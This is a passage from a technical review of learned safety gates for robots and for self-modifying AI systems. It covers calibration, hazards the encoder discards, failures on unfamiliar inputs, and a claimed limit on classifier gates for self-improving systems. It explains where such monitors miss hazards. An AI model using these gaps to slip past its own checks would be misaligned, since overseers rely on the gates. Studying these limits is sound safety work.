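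Guard models' probabilities also depend on an assumed base rate of unsafe messages. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability by assuming that half of all messages are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, a reported 50% should be 1%, and a reported 90% should be about 8%. They note that the true proportion is often unknown.

The base rate can also change which detector is best. Hu compares models by the cost

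> (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With 5% harmful items and equal costs, OLMo's cost is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much more accurate Qwen2.5-32B, because OLMo rarely flags anything. If a miss is ten times as costly, OLMo's cost is 0.36 and Qwen's is 0.22.

A detector that estimates distance can also become miscalibrated when the car's surroundings change, even if the sensor and network stay the same. Suppose it reads 0.2 m too high half the time and 0.2 m too low the other half. A reading of 0.3 m then means a true distance of either 0.1 m or 0.5 m. If the car is equally often at each, the true distance averages 0.3 m and the detector is calibrated at that reading. In a crowded car park, where the car is at 0.1 m nine times as often as at 0.5 m, the average falls to 0.14 m.

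### Hazards that the camera does not show

A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. Suppose a robot tilts bottles, half of which are full, and its camera cannot see inside them. A detector that gives every tilt a 50% risk of a spill is calibrated, but the gate can only accept all the tilts or refuse them all.

The score also misstates the danger when the *encoder*, the network that compresses observations into latents, maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent. Any score computed from that latent is the same for both states, so the gate must be wrong about one of them. Training the detector better or changing the threshold can't fix this. The observation may lack the information needed to distinguish the two states, or the encoder may have discarded it.

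Kim and colleagues studied the first problem with the pan of wax. Wax looks different in a colour image as it melts, but the image does not show its temperature. Using 180 recordings of a person operating the arm, they trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images, then trained a gate and a fallback in each. The main controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the fallback had to lift it in time. It did so in all 20 trials with both kinds of image, but failed in 17 of 20 with colour images alone.

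These failures involved false predictions of danger as well as late interventions. In test predictions, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one such case, it predicted that the wax would overheat even as the arm lifted the pan away from the heat. Training a fallback on such predictions does little to favour lifting the pan over leaving it where it is.

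In one simulation, colour images of a vehicle on a hot surface showed signs of overheating only after the vehicle left the surface. The fallback trained on those images kept the vehicle where it was, so it overheated without the images ever showing any damage. With thermal images, the fallback drove the vehicle off in time.

Kim and colleagues check for missing information before deployment by estimating what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. For the wax, the fraction was 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with thermal ones. Accuracy was 87% with colour and 97% with thermal, which makes the colour camera look far more adequate than it was. One reason is that most test images were safe, so a detector that always output "safe" would have been right most of the time.

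This measure describes only the present moment. In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A model using only colour images scored 0.96 because the images clearly show a spill once it has happened, but they do not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 runs with a full bottle and no active gate, the colour-only model had put the risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

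They then used conformal prediction to set a limit on the predicted risk for each model, with δ at 12%. The limit was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the colour-only model. In new trials with a full bottle, both gates let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 runs, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the gate with touch allowed pouring in 60% of runs and the colour-only gate in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only gate about as safe as the gate with touch, but also made it refuse most harmless pours.

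Extra sensors can also help when they are available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model for the wax that received only colour images but had to predict thermal ones. Its fallback learned to lift the pan and did so in all 20 trials. The temperature at which the gate intervened still varied, averaging about 67 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, because the colour images did not show precisely when to intervene.

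### Hazards that the encoder discards

Sometimes the camera captures a hazard but the encoder discards it. Training an encoder to predict the next latent does not particularly reward keeping an obstacle that does not help with that prediction. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) built a simulated task to measure the effect of discarding such obstacles.

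A planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze, with a block placed at random in one of seven positions. Each encoder received two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The walls never moved, so position and velocity were enough to predict most wall collisions, but only the images showed the block. Each action was five pushes, and the fallback was to brake. The researchers counted an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, of which about 17% were hazards.

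They compared three ways of giving the gate a latent:

- The *planner latent* comes from the planner's own world model, trained without safety labels.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from a similar world model that also had to predict the safety labels during training.
- The *safety latent* comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. It has 20 numbers, while the others have 192.

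The researchers measured how well each latent separates safe actions from hazards by grouping similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions and no hazards, another holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe actions and 40 hazards. Of the 100 safe actions, 40 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 40%. A gate that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse everything in the last two cells, including those 40 safe actions. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a gate can refuse.

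The gates in the experiment were less crude because they could make different decisions within a cell. The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent and set its threshold by conformal prediction, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes and δ = 0.02.

| Gate's input | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
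| Planner latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety latent | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three gates accepted about 2% of hazards, the rate they were calibrated for. But the gate using the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Its overall rate was still about 2% because it caught nearly all the others. This gate also refused almost twice as many safe actions as the gate using the safety latent.

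A further test confirmed that the planner latent had not retained the block's position. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With the planner latent, the gate made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. With the safety latent, it was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. With the jointly trained latent, it was right about both in only 10%, so adding safety labels to the world model's training had achieved little.

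Overlap helps reveal large differences between latents, but its value depends on how many clusters the researchers use. With 200 clusters instead of 100, overlap was 84–86% for the planner latent, 78–81% for the jointly trained latent and 37% for the safety latent. These figures make the jointly trained latent look slightly better than the planner latent, although its gate refused safe actions slightly more often at δ = 0.02.

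How well a classifier uses its information also matters. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions at the same δ, more than the one with the safety latent. It had all the information it needed but evidently used it less well. Mootz and colleagues therefore warn that their results compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible classifier for each latent.

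Finally, they ran the planner with each gate in 150 episodes. The start and the goal were on the same side of the block in 109 of these, so the goal was reachable. The first two columns of figures below cover those 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150.

| Gate | Goal reached | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
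| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The gate with the safety latent prevented most collisions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a gate. But 6% of its runs ended at a wall, more than with any other gate, so the planner runs are evidence that this gate is less obstructive, not that it is safer. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the safety latent used a different classifier here that was trained together with its encoder.

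All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The guaranteed limit on misses applies only to random actions like those in the recordings. A planner proposes different actions, and the researchers leave covering those to future work.

### Extra margins for a latent certificate

A control barrier function can also run on latents, but a proof that it works in latent space doesn't automatically apply to the physical machine. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the extra margin needed for errors in the world model.

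Suppose the barrier h never falls faster than αh per second according to the world model. The real latent may move differently, at a rate that differs from the prediction by up to w. If the slope of h is at most L, this error can lower h by a further L·w per second:

> dh/dt ≥ −α·h − L·w

When h has fallen to −L·w/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h can fall no further. The extra margin is therefore L·w/α. For example, suppose h is in metres with a slope L of 1, the model's speed prediction is off by at most w = 0.1 m/s, and α is 2 per second. The margin is then 5 cm.

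This guarantee also requires that no unsafe state maps to any latent the barrier treats as safe. Lutkus and colleagues include this as a condition but do not measure how far an encoder is from meeting it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, turn it into a second margin, which they call the *fiber defect*. For each latent, they choose one of the states that share it as a reference. The fiber defect D is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at the reference. If the barrier does not overstate safety at the reference state, then

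> true safety ≥ −(L·w/α + D)

where D is now the largest defect over all latents that the system can reach. To keep true safety above zero, the designer has to raise the barrier's threshold by this total and check that the barrier condition still holds there.

Suppose the braking car's encoder keeps the distance to the wall and drops the speed. At 0.8 m from the wall, the safety value V is 0.8 m for a car at rest and 0.3 m for one moving at 2 m/s, but the encoder gives both the same latent. With the car at rest as the reference, the defect is the difference between these values, 0.5 m. If the car can go up to 4 m/s, the defect rises to 2 m. A gate that uses only the present distance would need these margins to allow for braking.

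The defect can also be infinite. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with a hidden quantity that lowers true safety as it grows. If this quantity starts at zero, it stays there and the system remains safe, but if it starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and safety falls without limit. The world model predicts the latents perfectly in both cases, so w is zero. Because the latents and actions are also identical in both cases, no barrier on the latents can guarantee safety, and no monitor that uses only the latents and actions can detect the failure.

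The defect becomes infinite only if the hidden quantity does not affect the latents, grows on its own and can lower safety without limit. If the quantity decays on its own, as a passing disturbance might, the defect can stay finite. For linear systems, engineers can check for all three conditions before training a controller or a barrier.

In one simulation, a cart balances a pole on a 4-metre track. The cart must not leave the track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Two runs with the same initial pole movement but different starting positions and speeds for the cart produced identical latents throughout. In one run, the cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other it left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

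They then trained 60 small encoders for the same machine. Half had an extra training target that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The world-model error was slightly higher on average for these encoders (1.29 against 0.96), so it did not identify the better ones. The estimated fiber defect did identify them, as its median was 0.80 without the extra target and 0.03 with it, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge.

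Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test run. But after the researchers subtracted both margins, the estimated bound could still show safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra target and for none of the 29 successful encoders without it. The count for encoders with the target depends on the chosen α, and fell to 3 of 30 when α was 1 instead of 4. The researchers estimated both margins from samples, so they present them as a way to diagnose an encoder, not to certify one. Their encoders also received the cart's exact physical state, which a camera-based world model does not have.

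## What goes wrong outside the training data?

A detector can fail on inputs unlike its training data, even when those inputs contain all the information it needs. A robot meets such inputs when it enters a new room or picks up a new load. The network still outputs a score, but the score alone does not show how little of the training data resembled the input. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) point out in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* that most modern networks have no worst-case error bound that is practical to compute.

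### A straight line to the next hazard

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so an input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with a hazard at 0 m, and its detector learns from positions between 0 and 5 m. The distance to the hazard is the position x, and the detector learns this perfectly. There is a second hazard at 20 m, where the robot has never been.

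| Position | True distance to the nearest hazard | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 0 m |
| 15 m | 5 m | 15 m | 10 m |
| 19 m | 1 m | 19 m | 18 m |
| 20 m | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |

The score keeps rising up to the second hazard. To stop the robot there, ε would have to be at least 20 m, and the gate would then block every position in the training range.

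Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a related result for networks that output probabilities. With two classes, such a network computes a score for "safe" and a score for "failed", and the difference between them sets the probability:

> P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f_safe − f_failed))

When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually enters a last region, where the difference between the scores is a·t + b, with a and b constant. Unless a is zero, the difference grows without limit and the probability of one class approaches 100%. The constant a can be zero throughout a region only if both scores have exactly the same slope there, which the researchers consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the difference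 by a constant, so a larger t produces the same confidence. Refusing to act on low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

The theorem doesn't determine which class the network will predict, so the network may confidently predict failure instead of safety. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Positions and speeds can be far outside their training range, but pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover camera images.

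### Drift towards a constant

For images, experiments suggest a different pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with three loss functions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. They also found exceptions, such as images altered to cause errors, and can't yet say exactly when the pattern holds.

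If a network's predictions approach a constant in unfamiliar scenes, whether the gate is cautious there depends on that constant. For a network trained to minimise squared error, the best constant prediction is the average distance in the training data. If that average is 2 m, a gate that accepts actions when the predicted distance exceeds an ε of 0.15 m will tend to accept actions in unfamiliar scenes.

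When a detector has no information about an action, the best risk estimate it can output is the share of failures in its training data. About 17% of the recorded actions in Mootz and colleagues' maze were hazards, so a gate that refuses actions above 10% risk would tend to refuse unfamiliar ones. If only 1% had been hazards, the same gate would tend to accept them.

With the hinge loss used for latent safety filters, the best constant score could be positive or negative, because every constant between −c and c produces the same loss, 2c. Kang and colleagues did not test this loss.

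### Imagined escapes

A latent safety filter also depends on a world model, which can mispredict what happens next. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car enters a failure region missing from the training data, and the world model "teleports" it to a safe state. The detector then gives a high score to a latent that looks familiar and safe.

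One such false escape can corrupt the learned safety value function. In the earlier example with four states, state B had a margin of 2 but led only to the failed state C, so V(B) was −1. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that one action leads from B to the safe state D, where V is 1. The safety Bellman equation uses the value of the best action, so V(B) becomes min{2, 1} = 1, and B looks safe even though failure is unavoidable. Wrongly predicting failure after one action often does less harm, because V stays the same as long as an equally good action remains.

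Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied when such errors occur. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks, from robot manipulation to Atari games, and held out ten more tasks. They describe three kinds of error:

- **Wrong scene.** The encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a similar one from training. In a new maze, for example, the robot and the goal may be in the right places but the walls come from a different maze.
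- **Ignored action.** The predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. A gate would then give braking and accelerating nearly the same score.
- **Impossible event.** The prediction departs from the rules of the task, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from thin training data. On the ten unseen tasks, the model's predictions were far less accurate than repeating the last image, but they became more accurate than that after further training on 50 recordings of each task. The encoder and decoder also reproduced images from unseen tasks much worse than images from familiar ones, while an existing network trained on a far larger collection did about equally well on both. These results support their argument, although the existing network also differed in design.

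The researchers then looked for warning signs that need no labels. They measured how much a predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again, how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of its computation, and how much it varies when the computation starts from different random noise. They adjusted each measure for the amount of movement in the task, because fast scenes raise all three.

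On 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each measure and prediction accuracy had an absolute value of about 0.8, so the measures separate good predictions from bad ones fairly well. But these sequences came from the 200 training tasks, and the test measured image accuracy rather than missed hazards. A prediction can get nearly every pixel right and still leave out a small obstacle. *MEND* (2026) reports that a small part of the latent accounts for a disproportionate share of the error, and that errors grow as the imagined sequence gets longer. Hansen and Wang also caution that their results may not hold for larger models or real robots.

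A world model can make wrong predictions when the physics is unfamiliar, even if the scene looks familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained one on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing latent safety filters, including some designed to become more cautious when their model seems unreliable, let the car hit an obstacle. If the braking car similarly moved at 3 m/s when its model predicted 2 m/s, it would need 1.13 m to stop instead of 0.5 m, and an ε of 0.15 m would cover less than a quarter of the difference.

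### Too confident or too cautious

Errors outside the training data can also make a gate too cautious, as happened with Nakamura and colleagues' filter when it was trained on recordings with no right turns. Cao and Bansal note that an inaccurate world model can make a filter either overconfident or too conservative. These experiments show errors in both directions but don't establish how often either occurs in general.

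The corridor example suggests why a robot with a working gate may still encounter more of the dangerous errors. At −10 m, beyond the first hazard, the detector's straight line gives a score of −10 m, which is a false refusal if that position is safe. But the robot would have to pass through the known hazard to get there, and the gate prevents that. The robot reaches unfamiliar ground mainly by moving away from the known hazard, and the score rises in that direction.

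### Picking the luckiest error

Even if a detector overestimates the distance to failure as often as it underestimates it, a planner that picks the action with the largest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose the planner compares 100 equally safe actions, and the detector's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 cm. The planner will pick the action with the largest overestimate, which is 2.5 standard deviations on average, or 15 cm. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

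| Actions compared | Average overestimate for the chosen action | Chance that it exceeds 15 cm | ε needed to keep that chance at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 0.6% | 15 cm |
| 10 | 9 cm | 6% | 19 cm |
| 100 | 15 cm | 46% | 23 cm |
| 1,000 | 19 cm | 99.8% | 26 cm |

An ε of 15 cm would be ample for a planner that chose actions at random, but it fails almost half the time for one that takes the best of 100 actions. Testing the detector on random actions won't reveal this problem, because the errors average out. A more thorough search makes the problem worse.

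These figures are too pessimistic if the errors are correlated. Similar actions often get similar errors, and an error shared by all 100 actions gives none of them an advantage. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the average overestimate falls by half. If some actions are safer than others, part of the top-scoring action's lead is also real.

But errors outside the training data can be much larger than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose the world model imagines a false escape for one action in 1,000, and the detector overestimates that action's safety by several metres. A set of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of containing such an action, and if it does, the planner will probably choose it. Raising ε by a few centimetres would not prevent this.

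The effect is smaller if the planner ranks actions by progress towards the goal and the gate checks only the top-ranked one, because the detector's errors then don't affect the ranking. It returns if the planner keeps submitting alternatives until the gate accepts one. Training involves a similar selection, because the safety Bellman equation takes the highest value over all actions at every step. However, the resulting value can't exceed the current margin.

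### States that only a gated machine visits

Engineers often calibrate a gate on recordings made without it, but switching it on changes where the machine goes. Suppose 90% of the recorded hazards are fast approaches to a wall, of which the gate misses 1%, and 10% are slow nudges from close range, of which it misses 11%, for an overall miss rate of 2%. With the gate running, the car stops near the wall and the driver keeps trying to creep forward. If nudges now make up 90% of the hazards, the miss rate rises to 10%, even though the detector and ε are the same. The new hazards are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the original limit doesn't apply.

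Feldman and colleagues saw such a change when they barred their quadcopter from the suspected unsafe region and it began to make new kinds of mistakes. The change can be harmless if the gate keeps the machine in states that the recordings cover well. Engineers can collect new recordings with the gate on, but changing ε may lead the machine into new states again.

### Gates for systems that modify themselves

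The problem could be worse for a system that changes its own parameters, since every accepted change produces a different system for the gate to evaluate. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims that a learned classifier cannot guard such a system indefinitely. The main theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes keep coming from the same two distributions, so it does not rely on any shift in the data. Scrivens is the sole author of both this preprint and its experimental companion.

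At step n, the system proposes a change and the gate accepts or refuses it. Let δₙ be the miss rate at that step and aₙ the share of safe changes that the gate accepts. Scrivens requires that

> δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits total risk, and the second lets the system keep improving. The theorem also assumes that any set of feature values with a positive probability among safe changes has a positive probability among unsafe changes.

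A simple case shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose no feature values are more than M times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Whatever the gate accepts, its share of the safe changes is then at most M times its share of the unsafe ones:

> aₙ ≤ M·δₙ

If the miss rates add up to 1, the accepted shares can add up to at most M. Scrivens makes a weaker assumption, which lets the ratio be unlimited if very high values are rare enough, and derives aₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1. The two conditions then conflict whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is standard and that the theorem does not cover some slower rates of decline.

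A second result covers a limited number of steps. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and the gate's miss rates over a million steps add up to 1. Its acceptance rates for safe changes then add up to at most 87, compared with 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe changes at each step.

The companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tests 18 classifier gates on random changes to a 240-parameter neural controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of the changes were safe. One gate accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones, so it barely distinguished them. A deep network that classified every training example correctly did little better on new changes.

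Scrivens reports that all 18 gates failed, but the test requires a gate's miss rates to have a finite sum, so any gate with a constant miss rate above zero would fail. In an easier artificial test, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, which also counted as a failure.

### The ball alternative

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a distance check. Start from a controller that has passed a full safety test on a fixed set of situations, and let m be the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle during that test. Let L be the most the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts new parameters only if they lie inside a ball of radius m/L around the tested ones. The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in any of the tested situations.

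In the main experiment, this gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At that larger scale, this gate would have accepted fewer than one change in a million.

Scrivens lets the system move further by repeating the full safety test at the edge of the ball and drawing a new ball there. In tests on a simulated arm among obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. These would have been impossible if m and L were correct, but L was an estimate in this experiment. Scrivens also calculates provable limits for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters.

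For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, L was again an estimate. The ball accepted 151 of 200 training steps without a full test, but the final model did not meet the safety standard on 50 test prompts.

### Does the theorem reach ordinary gates?

The ball gate escapes the theorem because the overlap assumption does not hold for it. The gate accepts or refuses a change based on one number, the distance from the tested parameters, and it can avoid all misses because every change close enough to those parameters is safe. A classifier that used the same number would escape the theorem too. The contrast Scrivens draws between classification and verification is therefore about which information the gate has and what anyone can prove from it.

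The theorem requires safe and unsafe states to mix everywhere in the latent, so it doesn't apply to the braking car, whose distance and speed determine whether it can stop. A camera-based latent may mix safe and unsafe states, but not necessarily everywhere. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, more than half of the safe actions fell in cells of the safety latent that contained no recorded hazard. Those cells may still contain unrecorded hazards, but the result doesn't support the assumption of complete overlap.

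Even with complete overlap, the ceiling depends heavily on how well the features separate safe from unsafe. Scrivens measured separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three simulated robots. The maze gate with the safety latent missed 2.1% of hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, which implies a separation of about three standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. Scrivens's formula would then put the ceiling over a million steps at about 40,000 instead of 87. At five standard deviations, the ceiling would be about 600,000, more than the 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe changes.

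Most engineers also don't require total risk to stay finite forever. They set a limit per flight hour or per day of work, and a gate with a constant miss rate can meet it if hazards are rare enough. Scrivens's first condition adds up miss rates without weighting them by how often hazards occur. At a miss rate of 2%, a million proposals add 20,000 to that sum. But if only one in 100,000 is hazardous, the gate would let through 0.2 hazards on average.

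## Can the gate widen its margin when its estimate is unreliable?

A fixed ε has to be large enough for the detector's worst conditions, so a gate that needs a wide margin in fog has to keep it in clear weather too. Outside the training data, the error can be too large for any practical ε to cover. Researchers have therefore tried to make gates stricter only where the estimate is poor. A gate can reject unfamiliar situations outright, widen its margin as a measured uncertainty rises, or tighten its threshold after predictions turn out wrong.

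### Treating the unfamiliar as failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, a method for avoiding unfamiliar situations. Alongside the world model, the researchers train an *ensemble* of five small networks (ten for a simulated car) on the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights and learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and an action. The networks end up with similar predictions where there are plenty of recordings, but their predictions usually differ where there are none, because nothing in training makes them agree there.

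The disagreement, u, then becomes part of the margin function:

> new margin = min{ g, κ·(τ − u) }

Here g is the learned margin, τ is the highest disagreement that still counts as familiar, and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. When the disagreement u exceeds τ, the new margin is negative, so the filter treats the situation as a failure however safe it looks. The researchers train V and the fallback on this new margin. The unsafe set therefore grows to include states from which the robot can't avoid unfamiliar situations, and the fallback learns to steer back towards situations the recordings cover.

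This can block the false escapes that corrupt a learned V. In the earlier four-state example, the world model wrongly predicted a step from the doomed state B to the safe state D, which raised V(B) from −1 to 1. Suppose u exceeds τ by 0.5 on that step and κ is 1. The margin on arrival is then −0.5, so V(B) is min{2, −0.5} = −0.5, and the gate again keeps the robot out of B.

The networks have to evaluate the whole step, including the action, because a world model often maps an unfamiliar situation to a familiar-looking latent. In one test with a simulated car, a filter that checked only how common each predicted latent was classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

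### Separating disagreement from noise

Some outcomes stay unpredictable however much data the researchers collect. A wobbling block may fall either way, for example. If the filter treated this kind of noise as unfamiliarity, it would refuse many ordinary actions. Each network in the ensemble therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and UNISafe measures

> u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

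where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If two networks both predict that a block will land somewhere within 5 cm of the same spot, pooling their predictions changes nothing and u is zero. If they predict equally narrow ranges around two spots far apart, the pooled prediction is more spread out than either one, and u is ln 2, or about 0.69.

To test the difference this makes, the researchers simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each version ran from 1,000 random starting positions with the same ε:

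| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Counting noise as uncertainty prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The standard version of UNISafe was the best compromise, though it still failed in one run out of five. Its advantage was larger in a harder test with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, where it reduced failures from 52% to 22%, while the ordinary filter reduced them only to 49%.

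### Calibrating on familiar data alone

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a robot has never seen, so the researchers set τ from familiar recordings kept out of training. For each recording in the block task, they find the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below. They then choose τ so that about 95% of these levels fall below it. With 100 recordings, τ is the 96th-smallest level.

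The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, a new recording from the same source will have at least 95% of its steps at or below τ. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. For example, five networks that always agreed would satisfy the guarantee without ever detecting anything.

The choice of τ still matters. In the simulated car test, raising τ by 0.3 increased the filter's pass rate for unsafe states from 5% to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the refusal rate for safe states from 7% to 15%.

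UNISafe is most useful when the training data contain few failures. In another car task, the researchers started with 1,000 careful recordings that never entered the unsafe set and added varying numbers of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. With no random recordings, the ordinary filter scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 0.84. With 50, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500 or more, both filters scored 0.97. The researchers also used the car's true position to turn off the penalty outside the mapped area, where disagreement was high but the car could drive safely. A robot with only a camera could not do this.

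The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that touched nothing. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe, although the ordinary filter had a stricter ε (0.2 instead of 0.05) to compensate for its inflated scores. This is strong evidence that UNISafe prevents collapses, but a replay of fixed actions can't show whether the robot would still complete the task.

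If even the fallback would lead to an unfamiliar situation, UNISafe stops the robot and signals for help. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Widening the margin with uncertainty

Halting at every unfamiliar sight is unnecessary if the gate can keep a greater distance instead. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, scale the margin to the uncertainty. Their detector estimates the distance and direction of an obstacle from a laser scan or a camera image, and a second program outputs an uncertainty score U for each input. On familiar data with known answers, they compute the worst ratio of true error to uncertainty:

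> φ = the largest value of |true error| / U

For a new input, the assumed error is φ·U, where U is the uncertainty score. In one experiment, φ for the distance estimate was 0.037 m per unit of uncertainty and U averaged 4.3 on familiar data, so the assumed error was about 0.16 m. U was roughly 2.5 times as large for unfamiliar obstacles, which raises the assumed error to about 0.4 m.

The filter then uses a control barrier function h with an extra term:

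> dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + E·(A + B·|a|)

E combines the assumed errors in distance and direction, |a| is the size of the action, and A and B measure the barrier condition's sensitivity to errors in the estimated state. Greater uncertainty makes the filter intervene sooner, and larger actions need a larger allowance. Yun and Azizan estimate A and B from samples. A large E can leave no action that meets the condition, so they also let the filter break it at a penalty, which means the formula is not a guarantee in practice.

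They tested it on a simulated model car whose detector had learned only from round obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. One version measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. The other used SCOD, which needs only one network and checks whether its output depends on its weights in the same way for a new input as it did for the training data. Each version drove 1,000 runs:

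| Filter | Goal reached | Stuck | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was better than SCOD at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but it made the car much less useful. Its scores often rose tenfold or more on unfamiliar obstacles, and the margin rose with them. A score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs very well and still be a poor guide to the size of the error.

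The success with SCOD is also unexplained. The true distance was inside the assumed error range only 21% of the time, and the true direction 54% of the time. Yun and Azizan say they were not aiming for coverage, and the wider margin evidently helped. But the cars avoided the obstacles even though the assumed error was usually too small, so the result may not carry over to other obstacles or controllers.

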